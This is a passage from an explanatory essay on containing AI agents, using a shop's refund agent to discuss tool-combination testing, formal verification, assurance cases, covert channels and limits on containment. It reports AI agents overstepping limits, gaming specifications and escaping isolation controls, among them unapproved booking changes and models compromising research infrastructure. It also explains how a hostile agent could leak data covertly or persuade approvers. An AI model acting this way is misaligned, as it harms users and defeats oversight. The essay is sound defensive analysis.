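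Ananto and colleagues used ToFu to test 273 servers that offer tools through MCP. After removing duplicates and false alarms, they had 253 reproducible bugs in 118 servers. Of these bugs, 64 involved access to files outside the permitted folder. Five other methods, which look for partly different problems, flagged 88 servers where ToFu had found no confirmed bugs. Many of those findings are unconfirmed, but a clean result from one tester is still weak evidence that a tool is safe.

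Generated tests cover only a sample of inputs, but when an interface is small enough, engineers can try every input. In the rebuilt refund agent, the model can give only 15 answers for an order of three items, so the program can test all 15. It can't test every sequence of requests, which is why the shop also needs the proof by induction.

### Combined tools and missing evidence

Tools that are safe separately may be harmful together. *ChainFuzzer* (2026) reports 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of 20 agent applications, and about 83 per cent of the vulnerabilities required more than one tool. Suppose the refund agent had one tool that adds notes to orders and another that includes an order's notes in a reply. The agent could copy Ann's address into a note on Bob's order, and the next reply to Bob would disclose it.

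OpenAI advises treating tests of such tool combinations as security tests in their own right. An agent with 20 tools has 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three, so engineers may have to choose which to test. They could start with pairs in which one tool reads private or untrusted data and the other sends or changes something.

Tests should also cover missing and outdated evidence. Microsoft's agent was instructed to complete five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine. The logging service failed after the third check, and the agent wrongly shut the machine down because it matched the situation to a past case in which a shutdown had been safe. To test the refund agent, engineers could switch off the courier's records halfway through a request, or supply last week's copy. The request should then go to staff.

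Such tests are harder to interpret when they use a real model, because the model decides what to read. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gave agents false tool results in simulated retail and airline tasks. In one case, a tool reported that it had changed a reservation when it hadn't. The agent could discover this by rereading the reservation, but might do so too late or not at all.

In 44 runs, an agent relied on the false information and also saw evidence against it at some point. The evidence arrived before the agent first used the information in only 17 of them, so the other 27 should not be counted as cases of ignoring the evidence. With a test program, engineers can control both when the evidence arrives and when the program acts.

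### Breaking each trusted part

The refund guarantee depends on several parts of the system working. Engineers should make each one fail in the test copy. They should also let the test program take over parts that the guarantee supposedly doesn't rely on.

| Part | Failure to create | Result the shop wants |
|---|---|---|
| Running total | The service restarts from that morning's backup | It pays no unattended refunds until it has rebuilt the total from the bank's records |
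| Clock | The time jumps forward by a day | It grants no new allowance until a second clock agrees |
| Connection to the bank | The bank pays, but its reply never arrives | It counts the refund as paid |
| Credential broker | The test program sends requests with the broker's own key | The cap still holds |
| Harness | The test program uses every credential the harness holds | The cap still holds |

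If the cap fails when the test program takes over the harness, the harness belongs in the trusted base, and the written guarantee should have listed it there.

OpenAI recommends following each test through to the affected system and keeping evidence of the attempt and the outcome. So if the harness reports that it blocked a refund, the checker still has to confirm that the simulated bank paid nothing.

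### What formal verification adds

Formal verification proves mathematically that a property holds in every case within a precise model of a system, usually with a computer checking each step of the proof. One of the best-known verified systems is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart).

The developers of seL4 have proved that its C code behaves as its specification describes. For some configurations, they have also proved that the compiled code matches the C code, and that one program can't read or change another's data, or interfere with its resources, without authorisation.

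seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions. The hardware must work correctly, and devices that write directly to memory must not overwrite the kernel. About 340 lines of low-level code in the Arm version and 1,200 lines of start-up code are outside the proof. The confidentiality proof excludes timing channels, which let a program infer secrets from how long operations take. The original paper, *seL4*, also assumed a correct compiler, but later work removed that assumption for supported configurations.

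The kernel's developers say nobody has found a functional error in its roughly 10,000 lines of verified code since 2009, though they have found small defects in every class of its unverified code. A designer who uses a verified component should therefore focus testing on its assumptions. Configuration matters too, because a correct kernel enforces whatever permissions its administrator sets. If those permissions let the agent's program edit the refund total, the kernel will allow it.

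The developers of Cedar, a language for writing access rules, used both proof and testing to check it. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how they wrote a model of the language in Lean and proved seven properties. For example, a rule that forbids a request always overrides one that permits it, and Cedar refuses any request that no rule permits.

The model has about 1,700 lines, while the program that applications use is written separately in Rust and has about 15,700. The proofs cover only the model, so the developers run both on millions of randomly generated inputs and check that they give the same answers. They also test some properties of the Rust code directly.

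Writing the proofs exposed four bugs, and testing found 21 more. Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine that the random tests missed. One was an error in how the Rust program decided whether something belonged to a group. The proofs couldn't catch it because the model didn't contain it, and the tests never generated an input that triggered it. Another, which the developers found while writing a proof, made Cedar's policy checker run forever on some rare inputs.

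Newer proofs cover tools that analyse policies, such as one that checks whether two policies allow the same requests. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) proves that five such analyses give correct answers if the underlying logic solver is correct and the inputs are well formed. Building the framework took 158 hours of modelling and 505 hours of proof. The five analyses then took one more working day.

Correct software can still apply a rule to false information. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* includes a rule against refunds more than 90 days after the order date. The rule takes that date from the agent's tool call. Unless something else checks the date, an adversarial agent could give yesterday's date for a two-year-old order, and Cedar would approve the refund. AWS acknowledges that such inputs come from the model, whereas a customer's membership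 tier comes from a login token that the model can't alter. A shop using this rule should likewise take the order date from its own database.

Cedar also keeps no record of earlier requests, which *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) identifies as a limit on its use with agents. Cedar could enforce the £50 limit by itself, but another program would have to keep the running total for the daily cap. The proofs about Cedar don't cover that program, so the shop would still have to test what happens when two refunds arrive together.

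### Writing an assurance case

An assurance case brings the results together by stating a claim, the argument for it, the evidence for each step and the remaining assumptions. Disselkoen and colleagues suggest using their proofs and tests in such a case, and cite earlier work on a radiation therapy system where writing one made the assumptions clearer.

The shop's claim might be:

> Whatever the model outputs, unattended refunds do not exceed £15,000 in a calendar day.

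The argument has four steps:

| Argument | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Every unattended refund goes through the payments service | A list of every account that can move the shop's money, and failed attempts to pay by other routes | The list is complete |
| The service refuses any refund that would exceed the cap | The proof by induction, and generated tests that include simultaneous requests | The live service runs the code that engineers tested |
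| The running total is correct | Tests with lost replies and restored backups, and a daily comparison with the bank | The bank's records are accurate |
| The agent cannot change the cap, the total or the clock | Failed attempts using the credentials of the harness and the broker | Administrators do not make the change for it |

A reviewer can challenge each row separately. The list of accounts is probably the weakest evidence, because engineers can't test a route that nobody has thought of. No row uses the agent's good behaviour as evidence, and a year without incidents wouldn't fill a gap in the table.

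### When something changes

An assurance case describes the system at one moment. OpenAI warns that an update may give a read-only connector the ability to write, and recommends keeping the new action unavailable until the responsible person has reviewed it. Microsoft found that an MCP server could add to what it offered after approval, and that the protocol had no way to detect the change.

The shop could store a digest of each tool's name, description and inputs when it approves the tool, and block the tool if the digest changes. This wouldn't detect a code change that leaves all three the same, so the shop should also pin the version of every tool it runs itself.

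The effect of a policy edit can be hard to see. In one of AWS's examples, a rule allows bulk discounts except on limited-edition products, and an edit restricts that exception to orders of more than 200 items. The added condition makes the policy more permissive, because an order of 73 limited-edition items can now get a discount that the old rule denied. Cedar's analysis tool detects this by comparing the two versions across all possible requests. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* gives an example of the opposite mistake, in which an attempt to tidy up a photo-sharing policy locked owners out of their own private photos.

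Configuration drift occurs when small changes gradually move a live system away from its approved settings. For example, a manager might raise the cap to £40,000 for Christmas and forget to lower it. Each morning, a program could compare the live settings with the approved ones. It could also request a £51 refund on a test order. If the service pays the refund without approval, the approval check is no longer working as intended.

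The shop can decide in advance which events require a new review:

| Change | What to check again |
|---|---|
| New model or prompt | Behavioural tests and the monitor's error rates |
| New tool, or a new action in an existing tool | Other routes to the same effect, and combinations of tools |
| New credential, data source or network destination | What the agent can reach, and how data could leave |
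| New version of the payments service | Generated requests and component failures |
| Edited policy or limit | Every request that the old and new versions treat differently |
| Fewer approvals | The maximum completed effect |
| Incident or near miss | The assumption that failed, wherever else the shop relies on it |

A new model doesn't require new tests of the cap, because the old tests didn't depend on the model. But a more capable model might still find a flaw that those tests missed.

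### Five review questions

Microsoft's engineers now ask five questions when they review an agent platform. "No" is the safe answer to two of them, and another asks for a list, so the engineers' statement that any "no" means the agent isn't properly guarded doesn't quite fit. For each question, the table gives the answer a reviewer should look for and a way for the shop to check it.

| Question | Safe answer | Check at the shop |
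|---|---|---|
| Can the agent inspect, change or bypass the machinery that supplies its tools, identity, policy or credentials? | No | Try to read and alter the harness and broker from inside the sandbox |
| Can another tool or route produce the same effect without the control? | No | Try to give a customer money through vouchers or order changes |
| How can sensitive data enter the agent's environment or leave the system? | A complete list of paths | Put a fake address in a test order and search every outgoing message for it |
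| Can the platform show who asked for each serious action, what it did and affected, what data it carried, and the evidence and authority behind it? | Yes | Pick ten past refunds and trace each one through records the agent can't edit |
| Does the action reliably stop being automatic when evidence is missing, outdated or unclear? | Yes | Switch off the courier's records and confirm that the request goes to staff |

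The question about other routes is the hardest to settle. After a year in production, Microsoft was still finding gaps of this kind.

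## Which guarantees survive a capable, hostile agent

Suppose the refund agent's model is hostile, understands the whole design and is better than the shop's engineers at finding software flaws. It could misuse the authority it has, break the components that constrain it, leak information through channels the shop needs, or persuade staff to help it. If it also writes software for the shop, it could weaken the checks themselves. Each of these attacks has a partial remedy.

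### Harm within granted authority

A hostile agent can respect every limit and still give money away, because no limit can tell which refunds the shop owes.

On 10 August 2026, ABC News reported that an AI assistant had made unapproved changes in an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It had also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. The next day, the Australian Signals Directorate published a notice connecting the case with specification gaming, in which an agent achieves the literal objective in a way that conflicts with what the user wanted (ASD, 2026). The agency recommends that a person review an agent's actions, particularly those that may affect other users.

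Exact rules could have prevented both effects. The gym's server could refuse bookings outside the permitted period, and it could let each account change only its own place on a waiting list. But an agent could still reserve a place in every class that week and use only one, which would also keep other people out. The gym could limit the number of bookings too, but somebody has to foresee each kind of harm before writing a rule against it.

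In a British test described in AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. The agents had internet access by design, so they did not have to escape from anything. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, calls this an authority failure, as opposed to a containment failure, in which the agent defeats a security control. Bhushan proposes narrowing authority at each step from the person to the agent to the tool. AISI concluded that good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries.

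Narrowing the agent's authority can't eliminate this kind of harm while the agent still has a job to do. The shop can limit the remaining harm with random audits. Each morning, a separate program could randomly pick one in 20 of the previous day's refunds from the bank's records, and staff could check them against the warehouse and courier records. If the shop issues 400 refunds a day, staff would have 20 to check, which takes an hour at three minutes each.

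Each wrongful refund then has a 5 per cent chance of being audited, so on average the agent makes 20 before staff examine one. At £50 each, the average loss is £1,000, however slowly the agent makes the refunds. The chance that 59 wrongful refunds all escape audit is below 5 per cent (0.95^59), so the loss will usually stay under £3,000. An agent that pays out as fast as it can will still reach the daily cap before the first audit.

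The agent can't influence which refunds the program picks, so the audit rate passes the substitution test. The rest of the guarantee depends on staff recognising a wrongful refund. If they miss half of the wrongful refunds they examine, the average loss doubles to £2,000. They also can't always tell whether the agent misbehaved or the customer lied.

### Flaws in the trusted base

The £15,000 cap holds only while the payments service works correctly, and a capable agent may find a flaw in the service that every test missed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

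One response is to shrink the trusted base. The payments service in the rebuilt design accepts only an order number and an item number, which exposes far less to an attacker than a general database connection would. A verified kernel such as seL4 goes further, although a hostile agent could still attack the assumptions behind its proofs.

Another response is to add layers of defense. After the incident, OpenAI built network controls intended to stop a single compromised workload or supporting service from opening a route to the internet by itself.

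A second layer, like a second monitor, adds little if the same attack defeats both layers. Layers help more when they run different software under different administrators, because a flaw or stolen password that defeats one is then less likely to defeat the other.

The shop's bank could provide such a layer. The payments service needs at most £17,500 a day, which is £15,000 for unattended refunds and £2,500 for approved ones. The shop's finance staff could top up a separate refund account to that amount each morning, and the payments service would have access to no other account. An agent that took over the payments service completely could then take at most £17,500 before the next top-up.

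Physical separation removes some routes of attack. If the payments service runs on its own computer, the agent can't read its memory through a flaw in a shared processor or operating system. A machine with no network connection would be safer still, but the refund agent has to reach the payments service. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, point out that completely isolating an AI system would mean giving up its benefits.

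### Leaks through permitted channels

An agent that handles secrets and also produces output can hide the secrets in the output. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, describes a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data and wants to stop it from passing the data to the program's owner. The program might save the data in a file the owner can read, encode it in the bill for its services, or vary how hard the computer works while another program measures the machine's speed. Lampson calls the last route a covert channel because nobody intended it to carry information.

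It is easier to limit a channel than to remove it, as the bill shows. If the bill can be any whole number of pence from 0 to 1,023, it has 1,024 possible values and can carry 10 bits. Rounding it to the nearest pound leaves 11 values, or about 3.5 bits. Reducing this to zero bits requires that the customer be able to work out the bill in advance, so that the program cannot influence it.

Timing channels are harder to block. If the program has any effect on the machine's speed, however small, a suitable encoding can get a message through the noise. To prevent this, the operating system would have to slow the program down or generate dummy work until the load matched a pattern fixed in advance. Lampson suggests limiting the channel's capacity as a less demanding alternative for customers who can accept some leakage.

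*A Guideline on Covert Channels*, part of the US government's "Orange Book" on secure computer systems, suggests how much leakage to accept. It treats anything above 100 bits a second as high, since many computer terminals ran at about that speed, and anything below one bit a second as acceptable in most settings. The table shows how long it would take to leak different secrets at these two rates.

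| Secret | Size | At 100 bits a second | At 1 bit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-digit card number | 54 bits | About half a second | 54 seconds |
| 256-bit encryption key | 256 bits | 2.6 seconds | About 4 minutes |
| 10,000 addresses of 100 bytes each | 8 million bits | 22 hours | 93 days |
| Model weights of 1 terabyte | 8 trillion bits | About 2,500 years | About 250,000 years |

A limit on how fast data can leave a system protects large secrets, such as an AI model's weights, much better than small ones. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes early limits of this kind on the systems that hold its models' weights. Anthropic expects such limits to eventually make it very difficult to steal the weights undetected, even if an attacker has otherwise significantly compromised those systems. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* proposes a cap on the total data that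 a company's model servers send out, which is relatively simple to enforce.

It is better to keep small secrets away from the program. Lampson requires a confined program to remember nothing between calls, and the rebuilt refund agent meets this condition by starting a fresh session for each request. With 15 possible answers, the model can send about 3.9 bits per request, or roughly 1,560 bits a day. That would be enough for 29 card numbers, but each session contains only one customer's message, so the model has no other customer's data to send. Two sessions on the same machine might still signal to each other through the machine's speed. The shop could prevent this by handling requests one at a time.

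### Persuading the people who approve

Staff who approve refunds or raise caps are also part of the trusted base, and a hostile agent may be more persuasive than the people they usually deal with. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI changed attitudes more than laypeople or elite competitive debaters did. It then compared AI with 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. The canvassers shifted attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and the AI shifted them by 5.9 points more.

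No one in the experiments was approving an agent's actions. An approver who can look up whether the warehouse scanned a return needs to rely less on argument than someone forming an opinion on a public issue. But an agent might argue that the warehouse's record is wrong, and then the approver's task is closer to the one in the study. AISI found that in several cases in its own incident, the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

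The best protection is to keep the agent's words away from the approver, as the shop does by having the payments service describe each refund. Alfonseca and colleagues mention an older proposal to let a confined AI answer only yes or no. The rebuilt refund agent is nearly as restricted, because an entry like "item 2, damaged" leaves it little room to persuade anyone.

This won't work if the product is itself text that people have to read, such as legal advice or a proposed change to a program. The designer can then make persuasion less useful. Anthropic, for example, requires two people to authorise access to its model weights. The shop could likewise require two managers to agree before anyone raises the cap, and delay the change until the next day. The agent would then have to persuade both, and a colleague would have time to object.

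### Enforcement code written by the model

If the shop asks a coding model to write the payments service's check, the model becomes part of the trusted base. Under the substitution test, the adversary would then write the check and might leave refunds on one order number out of the running total. If there are ten million possible order numbers, a million random tests have about a 10 per cent chance of trying that one.

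With proof-carrying code, each program comes with a proof that it meets a stated rule, and a separate checker verifies the proof before the program runs. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) lists this as one way to get a guarantee without solving the general problem of judging programs. The shop's engineers could themselves write the rule that, for every sequence of requests, the day's unattended refunds never total more than £15,000. The model could write both the program and the proof. If the hidden exception breaks the rule, no valid proof exists, so the checker will reject the program whoever wrote it.

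The trusted base now contains the rule and the checker instead of the program's author. People should write the rule, because a hostile model could write one with a gap in it and then prove that its program meets that rule. A program can also satisfy the rule and still do harm it doesn't mention, such as copying card numbers into a log. An engineer may find it simpler to write a check as short as the daily cap by hand.

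Companies also use models to test their defences. OpenAI, for example, is investing in having its models continuously attack its isolation boundaries. If a model reports a flaw, engineers can reproduce it, so the report is useful even if the model is hostile. If it reports no flaws, they have nothing to reproduce, and a hostile model could have found one and hidden it.

### Is containment impossible in principle?

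Alfonseca and colleagues argue that nobody can build a general method for containing a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more intelligent than any human. Their proof uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually finish or run forever. Alan Turing proved that no program can answer this correctly in every case. The argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose a program called Harm can always tell whether running another program would harm people.
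2. Take any program T. Write a new program that first runs T in isolation and then, if T finishes, does something harmful.
3. The new program causes harm only if T finishes.
4. Harm could therefore tell whether T finishes, for any T. Turing showed that this is impossible, so Harm can't exist.

The theorem is correct, but it is about a demanding kind of containment. Alfonseca and colleagues define a containable machine as one whose controls stop it when it would do harm and let it act when it would not. The payments service is not designed to meet the second requirement. It refuses the 301st £50 refund of the day even if the customer is owed the money, and it does not need to predict what the agent will do.

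Pérez-Acle works out exactly what such a guard can achieve. The guard needs a checkable list that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse, but some harmless programs may be missing from the list. For example, a program might search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and do something forbidden only if it finds one. This program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. The conjecture was still open when the paper appeared in November 2026, so nobody could certify the program in advance, but a guard could block the forbidden action if the program attempted it.

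*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, makes a related objection. No procedure can judge every possible program, but engineers regularly prove properties of particular programs and can design programs to be easy to verify. Alfonseca and colleagues had already argued that a superintelligence must be able to run any program, and that restricting it would make it useless for the hardest problems. CSER doubts that useful work requires running arbitrary programs.

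Coding agents do run programs of their own choosing, so CSER's answer is weaker for them. The designer can still restrict what those programs can affect. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes a filter that checks each output of a model and replaces any unacceptable one with a harmless default. The filtered system always meets the filter's standard if the model finishes producing its output. Melo and colleagues say the main practical difficulty is defining the standard.

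Pérez-Acle's results also suggest that when an agent submits a program for approval, the designer should run it in a sandbox and block forbidden effects instead of relying on a quick inspection. A time limit makes it possible to decide whether a program will do something forbidden, but in the worst case a check that is always right takes about as long as running the program in a sandbox. When eight checkers each faced programs written to defeat them, only the one that simulated each program for the full time limit was always right. A test of 128 steps did catch every unsafe program that the researcher could classify among 2.2 million random ones, but a hostile agent would write programs to defeat the checker.

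*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) extends the impossibility result to systems that rewrite themselves. No algorithm can certify once and for all that every such system will stay safe as it changes, although this doesn't show that any particular system is unsafe. A guarantee such as the daily cap avoids this problem as long as the agent can't rewrite the payments service.

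### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want proofs that cover much more than a payment limit. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes an approach with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification, or a bound on the probability of harm, both according to the world model.

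Dalrymple and colleagues consider testing alone too weak for critical systems and compare AI with bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but a deeper theory of engineering later brought the rate below 0.4 per cent.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that Guaranteed Safe AI only shifts the problem to showing that the world model matches reality. He would rather researchers spend the time working out the threats directly. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* adds that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. A commenter replied that the laws of everyday physics are fully known, and that engineers can design systems to be verifiable. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which defends the proposal, calls the talk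 and Dickson's essay the two most substantive critiques its author knew of.

The objection is stronger when the guarantee involves more of the world. The world model for the daily cap contains little more than the payments service, the bank and a clock, and engineers can check each of them. A proof that the shop pays only refunds it owes would need a model that includes what happened to each parcel and whether each customer is honest. Nobody has a practical way to calculate that from the laws of physics. Even a narrow model can omit something important, as seL4's confidentiality proof omits timing channels.

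### Whether architecture is enough

The evidence is mixed on whether architecture is enough for present agents. Most of them do limited jobs, and their owners can restrict their access, cap their effects and keep backups. In AISI's incident, none of the agents tried to break out of the sandbox, so tighter limits on internet access would have prevented much of the trouble. But in OpenAI's incident, the models defeated controls that engineers had tested.

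Another view is that architecture mainly slows a hostile agent down, giving people a chance to notice it. Each more capable model may find flaws that its predecessors missed, so developers should use the time to repair their systems and study their models. In August, OpenAI had its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards and looked for more evidence of alignment. This approach works only if defences improve at least as fast as the models' ability to break them.

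A third view is that people will eventually need aligned models, because the most valuable work requires authority that no simple rule can limit. An agent that runs a hospital's operations or designs a company's security could do enormous harm through decisions that each look reasonable. Capping its effects tightly enough to make it safe would also stop it doing the job. But good behaviour in the past doesn't prove that a model is aligned.

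OpenAI says that preventing future incidents will take investment in both alignment and control. In tests after its incident, it found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual harness and system prompt. This is a large improvement, but it still depends on how the model is disposed to behave.

These views conflict less when applied to a particular job. Architecture is enough for the refund agent if the shop can afford to lose £17,500 in a day, and the same holds for a more capable model unless it can also get past the bank. If a job's worst permitted outcome would be intolerable, the owner has to rely on the model's disposition or not delegate the job.

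The table shows which of the shop's guarantees hold against different agents. It assumes the rebuilt design, with the separate refund account and random audits. In the last two columns, the hostile agent has taken over the named component, but the bank and the audit program still work.

| Guarantee | Mistaken or injected agent | Hostile agent | Hostile agent controlling the harness | Hostile agent controlling the payments service |
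|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unattended refunds stay within £15,000 a day | Holds | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| All refunds stay within £17,500 between top-ups | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Refunds go only to the card that paid | Holds | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Refunds above £50 wait for staff approval | Holds | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Staff can end unattended refunds within ten seconds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Fails, unless the bank can block the account that quickly |
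| One customer's data never reaches another | Holds | Holds, except for covert channels | Fails | Fails for data the service holds |
| Each refund has a 5 per cent chance of an audit | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Staff approve only refunds the shop owes | Depends on their judgement | Depends on their judgement | Depends on their judgement, and the agent may be able to contact them | Fails, because the agent controls what they see |
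| The shop pays only refunds it owes | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
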